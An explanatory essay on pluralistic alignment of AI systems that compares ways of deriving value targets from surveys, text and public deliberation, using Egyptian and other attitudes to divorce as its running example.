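Even with a perfectly accurate value estimate, a developer would still have to decide how an AI system should use it. A chatbot used in Egypt could report what Egyptians think of divorce, argue for the most common view, or only explain divorce law. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms: a model can present the range of reasonable answers, answer from a chosen viewpoint, or give each answer as often as a population does. Each form requires something different from a value estimate.

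### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. When a user asks whether divorce is justifiable, the model sets out the main positions instead of picking one.

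For this purpose an estimate has to find the positions people hold, and it can be vague about the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures:

coverage = positions the model gives that people hold ÷ all positions people hold

validity = positions the model gives that people hold ÷ all positions the model gives

Suppose Egyptians hold five distinct positions on divorce and a model presents four, three of which Egyptians hold. Its coverage is 0.60 (three of five) and its validity is 0.75 (three of four). The model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but that would lower its validity.

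Someone also has to decide how much support makes a view reasonable. In the WVS, 17% of Egyptians found divorce justifiable. That view belongs in the answer if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 20%. Errors in the estimates matter most for views near the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, an estimate eight points too low would remove this view from the answer, but the same error would not remove a view held by 60%.

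A developer could use both texts and surveys, collecting positions and reasons from writing and then polling a sample to see which have real support. A model that lists a fringe view next to a common one without comment creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but that requires accurate percentages.

There is very little evidence that models cover the right positions for a particular country. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work published up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that tested a form of pluralism against suitable human data. Four tested the range of positions that models present, but none did so for a named country or subgroup. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, which an earlier system did by combining several models. This training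 can teach a model to list views, but the developer still needs evidence about which views people hold.

### Steering to a chosen group

A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that someone has specified, such as a religion, a school of philosophy or a national culture. The estimate has to capture what sets the group apart. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may change its answers when told about a group without getting any closer to that group, so they compare

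improvement = distance from the group without the instruction − distance with it

By this measure, naming China in the prompt improved GPT-5's result by 0.060 in the test by Liu and colleagues. But more information doesn't always help. For Germany, adding five real survey results to an English prompt lowered GPT-5's similarity from 0.913 to 0.898.

Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, since any differences between groups in a model's answers would reflect stereotypes. A question about wife-beating would be a good test, because people in nearly every country condemn it.

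The evidence for steering is fairly good for rich countries with plenty of text and weaker for countries such as Iraq or Ghana. But users in those countries have the most to gain from steering, because default answers tend to fit them worst.

Developers may also want to set how strongly a model expresses a value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) found that strength hard to measure. Several language models scored texts from −10 (opposes the value) to 10 (supports it), and the sign of the score flipped between models 48% of the time. When the models ranked texts against one another instead, the rate fell to 29%. A developer who sets "tradition" to 6 out of 10 can't be confident that another model would score the resulting text as supporting tradition.

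Even an assistant that perfectly matches a country's average values can fail an individual user. An Egyptian who rates divorce at 9 gets little from an assistant that answers like an average Egyptian. Steering the assistant by people's stated values avoids some of this problem. When Kim and colleagues gave the model Phi-4 a profile of people's values, its accuracy in predicting their answers rose from 44.5% to 58.9% for groups defined by religion.

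### Matching a population's distribution

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. Out of 100 answers about divorce in Egypt, 17 would call it justifiable, 28 would call it unjustifiable and 55 would fall in between. This form of pluralism needs accurate percentages for every answer, and models often get these wrong or make opinion look too uniform.

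A small overall error can hide a serious mistake. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people's answers to a question split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones, but the prediction leaves out a view held by one person in ten.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form for simulating populations and trying out questionnaires. It suits an adviser poorly, because two women in Cairo who asked the same question on the same day could get opposite answers by chance. A developer could instead have the assistant describe the distribution, saying that Egyptians are divided and by how much.

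Models may match a distribution of opinions more closely before post-training than after it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, before post-training, models partly match the opinions in their training text. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard post-training makes models match populations less closely.

### Four targets for one question about divorce

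Suppose a developer has to choose a default answer for a woman in Egypt who asks whether it would be wrong to divorce her husband. Four candidate targets lead to different answers:

| Target | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| World average | One rating for everybody | Differences between countries |
| National distribution | 17% justifiable, 55% in between, 28% not justifiable | What she wants from the assistant |
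| Norm derived from the press | An invented score of −0.6, equal to 2.8 on the WVS scale | People who don't write for newspapers |
| Direct feedback or deliberation | Rules for a good reply | People who didn't take part |

Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't match every country at once. They call the average human distribution a plausible solution and hypothesise that it is the ideal goal. The average has the smallest total squared distance from the values it summarises. But Egypt scores 5.0 and the Netherlands 8.2, so their average of 6.6 is a compromise that neither country's people chose, 1.6 points away from each.

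The national distribution is more relevant to this user, and it would stop the assistant from telling her that Egyptians simply condemn divorce. A norm derived from the press would be much stricter in this example. It would be more useful for predicting how her neighbours will react than for learning what they privately think.

Direct feedback instead shows what people think a good reply looks like. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected such feedback for OpenAI. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The highest-rated criteria for a reply were a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, verifiable advantages with sources, a mention of the effects on gender equality, and simple analogies. These criteria give an assistant far more guidance than an average rating of polygyny would. However, participants had to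 be able to read English, which probably excluded most people in rural Senegal.

Participants in a deliberation hear evidence and one another's arguments before they decide. Egyptians might rate divorce higher or lower after that discussion, and neither the WVS nor the press can show which.

### How the weights change the world average

A world average is a weighted sum:

world average = sum of (country's weight × country's average), with weights that add up to 1

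Comparing the Netherlands and Egypt shows how much the weights matter. Egypt has roughly six times as many people, but the WVS has 1,919 Dutch ratings of divorce and only 1,191 Egyptian ones.

| Weighting | Average rating | Share who find divorce justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 6.6 | 43% |
| Each resident counts equally | 5.5 | 24% |
| Each respondent counts equally | 7.0 | 48% |

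The rows use the same opinions and differ only in how they weight them. Counting countries equally gives each Dutch person about six times the influence of each Egyptian. Pooling all the interviews without weights counts respondents equally, which favours whichever country had the larger sample. That is hard to justify as a global standard.

The other two weightings are both defensible. Equal weights treat nations as equals, as the United Nations General Assembly does, so with 66 countries and regions, China and Andorra each count for 1.5%. Population weights treat people as equals, but a few large countries then dominate the result, and any fault in their surveys has a large effect on it.

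A developer can calculate the target with both weightings and see whether the assistant's behaviour would change. The developer only needs to choose between the weightings if it would, and the reason for that choice has to come from outside the survey.

### From what people believe to what a system should do

Kenyan respondents' ratings of whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife averaged 3.4 on the WVS scale, where 1 means never. Few people would conclude that an assistant should be more tolerant of violent husbands in Kenya. The survey measures what people accept, and drawing any conclusion about the assistant from it requires the further premise that the assistant should go along with what people accept.

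The case for that premise is strong for funeral customs or forms of address, because people have a claim to live by their own customs and a foreign company has little standing to correct them. It is much weaker for violence, where the people who suffer under a norm may have had little say in it. Opinion also changes too fast to settle what is right. Kenyans' disapproval of divorce almost halved between Pew's two surveys, but it would be odd to say divorce became less wrong in those years.

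Defenders of surveys can reply that a developer who consults nobody still gives the model values, usually those of the company's staff and raters, and that these are no more certain to be right than the public's. A survey can at least show the company that most of its users disagree with something it took for granted.

One response is to let public opinion decide only within limits. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model matching a population's distribution of views would repeat a harmful view more often the more popular it was, and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, treat commitments based on human rights as relatively fixed and leave other rules open to revision. They follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in holding that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and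 reasoned discussion. Survey answers can't show whether people would reach such agreement, because respondents give them without discussion.

Johnson would use value estimates to describe models, not to prescribe what they should value. Used this way, a benchmark shows whose answers a model resembles. This is the most defensible use of a survey comparison, but a deployed assistant still has to answer users, so its developer must also decide what it should value.

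### Minorities within national averages

A model can predict a country's average response correctly and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a population consists of two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall.

Keeping only the values that a majority endorses causes a related problem. Suppose 75% of a country belongs to one group and 25% to another. If 65% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one endorse a value, overall endorsement is 51%. The value will then count as a national one, although 90% of the smaller group don't endorse it.

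Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) use such a rule for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. Their online survey, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, covered 51 candidate values and received 205 valid responses. They kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. They argue that a stricter threshold would exclude values that many people hold but that vary between regions and communities.

The sample is too small for this purpose. People who answer an online survey are not a random sample, but even if they were, the margin of error would be about 7 points at the usual 95% level, so a value with 54% support in the survey could easily lack a majority in the population. A community that made up a tenth of the respondents would have about 20 members in the survey, and its margin of error would be about 22 points.

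Muthugala and colleagues then turned the 40 values into training data. GPT-5-Mini matched 46,717 news reports from 2009 to 2023 to one value each and rewrote them as short scenarios with an explanation. This produced about 150,000 items in English, which the researchers machine-translated into Sinhala. The training data have no Tamil version, although the survey did.

Training on these items, mixed with general Sinhala instructions, improved two Qwen models on a test of 1,000 questions in both languages. The same method didn't work consistently for a third model, Aya-Expanse-8B. The test uses the same 40 values as the training data, so a better score shows that a model has learned the list. To find out whether it also answers more like Sri Lankans, researchers would have to compare its answers with a new, representative survey.

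*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger base because its dataset draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines nationally representative data from the WVS and the European Values Study. It is a preference dataset, used to train a model to favour some replies over others. Using survey answers this way assumes that people want an assistant to share their opinions, a question the surveys did not include.

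### What people want an assistant to say

An Egyptian who thinks divorce is never justifiable may still want a chatbot to explain divorce law accurately and without moralizing. Someone who accepts divorce may want it to suggest counselling first. WVS questions about issues can't reveal these preferences. When Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, many wanted more time for life outside work, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Because these users chose to use Claude, they aren't a representative sample of any population, but their answers illustrate how much a values questionnaire leaves out.

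For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta asked people to choose between replies to everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 participants in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with four replies to each. For most prompts, three of the replies were written to differ along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. A person grieving a loss, for instance, might prefer a reply that appeals to faith or one that says healing takes time.

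Zhang and colleagues also scored the replies of 21 language models. In English, nearly all fell on the secular and self-expressive side, compared with only 41% of the human scores. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, so a person's score on one axis came from roughly seven choices, and chance alone would spread such scores out. Another result doesn't have this problem: when a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

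This matters because companies often train models on people's choices between such replies, and people can't choose a view that none of the replies express. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The survey tradition helped in a modest way, by indicating the kinds of disagreement that the replies should cover.

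OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several prompts. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility.

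The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that did the ranking had already learned from human preference data, so it might have agreed with people whatever the Model Spec said. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals reflected their views.

*CoVal* draws on the same participants and records their reasons. It contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views. They tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people. As with national surveys, the average was easier to predict than the individual. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50%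 for guessing, while the crowd's combined ranking favored it about 75% of the time.

Researchers can also check whether a model expresses the same values when it answers survey questions as when it responds to practical requests. Pourdavood, in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude both as survey questions and as requests for advice, and compared the answers with data from 90 nations. If the answers differed between the two formats, the advice would better reflect what users experience.

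### Company constitutions and public ones

Anthropic uses a written constitution for Claude. In training methods that use such a document, a model revises its own answers to follow it, and feedback based on it then replaces some or all of the human ratings. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people at the company, several Claude models and many other contributors as its authors. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

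The document's great advantage over a set of ratings is that outsiders can read it and object to particular passages. But publishing it doesn't show that the public agrees with it, and the document doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages. Anthropic found that they do vary, and says that deciding how much they should vary would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

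Beltoft and colleagues propose a public alternative for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens and a deliberative body would draft a constitution together, and every provision would have one of three labels. A settled provision has no serious objections. A contested one records the main text alongside the minority's version. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a matter open, for example when the laws of different countries conflict.

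A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group and concerns values rather than facts. Survey data could help with the second condition by showing whether opinions on divorce differ between, say, religious and secular Danes, but they couldn't show whether the difference would survive discussion.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats in the deliberative body. The simulation can't show how a country would fill those seats with such people.

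### Why a target needs a date

Values change, and the surveys behind a target may already be old when training begins. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) uses WVS answers, which it dates to 2017–2021. It acknowledges that they may be out of date but defends them as some of the most recent and comprehensive data available. A model trained on those answers in 2026 and still in use in 2028 would follow opinions that were seven to eleven years old.

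How much a target's age matters depends on the topic. Kenyan disapproval of divorce fell by 29 points in 12 years, or about 2.4 points a year. If the decline was steady, a five-year-old target would be off by 12 points. Where opinion moves by half a point a year, the error would be 2.5 points, less than the sampling error of most surveys. Renewing every target on the same schedule would therefore be too slow for some questions and needlessly frequent for others.

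Survey interviews can take place years before the results are published, so a developer could record the interview date next to each target, along with a review date and the size of the change in opinion that would trigger an earlier review. OpenAI's specification already works a little like this. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as evolving and open to public feedback. Beltoft and colleagues go further, proposing scheduled reviews at which a minority's version can replace the main text. Their proposal also addresses the risk that a constitution that changes too easily stops constraining anyone.

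### Where estimates from text can help

Estimates from text are most useful for deciding what to ask people next. Suppose a researcher monitors 100 combinations of country and topic between two survey waves, and opinion has really shifted in ten of them. A text-based method that detects 70% of the real shifts and raises a false alarm for 20% of the other combinations will flag seven real shifts and 18 false alarms. Those flags would be far too unreliable to report as findings, but a short survey of the 25 flagged combinations would find seven of the ten shifts for a quarter of the cost of surveying all 100.

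Other uses need other checks:

| Use of text or a language model | Check it requires |
|---|---|
| Collecting positions and reasons on an issue | Ask a representative sample which ones they hold or consider reasonable |
| Estimating answers to a new question in a surveyed country | Ask part of the sample the question, and compare the error with that of a simple statistical model |
| Updating an old survey | Record the estimate before the next survey, then test whether it was closer than the old result |
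| Writing varied replies for people to choose from | Have people from each group confirm that a reply they would choose is among them |
| Finding gaps in a written specification | Have people judge the cases on which models disagree |

Researchers at Anthropic took the 3,307 values the company had found in Claude's conversations and wrote scenarios in which a model has to trade one value off against another. They then measured how much twelve leading models disagreed. Wide disagreement suggests that a model's specification leaves a conflict between values unresolved, but it doesn't show which value the public would favor.

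For a population that no survey has reached, a text-based estimate may be the only one available. It is also likely to be least accurate for such populations, because they often write less online. A developer could use the estimate provisionally and label it as unchecked. Before treating it as a target, the developer would need interviews with at least a few hundred randomly chosen people from that population, in their own languages.
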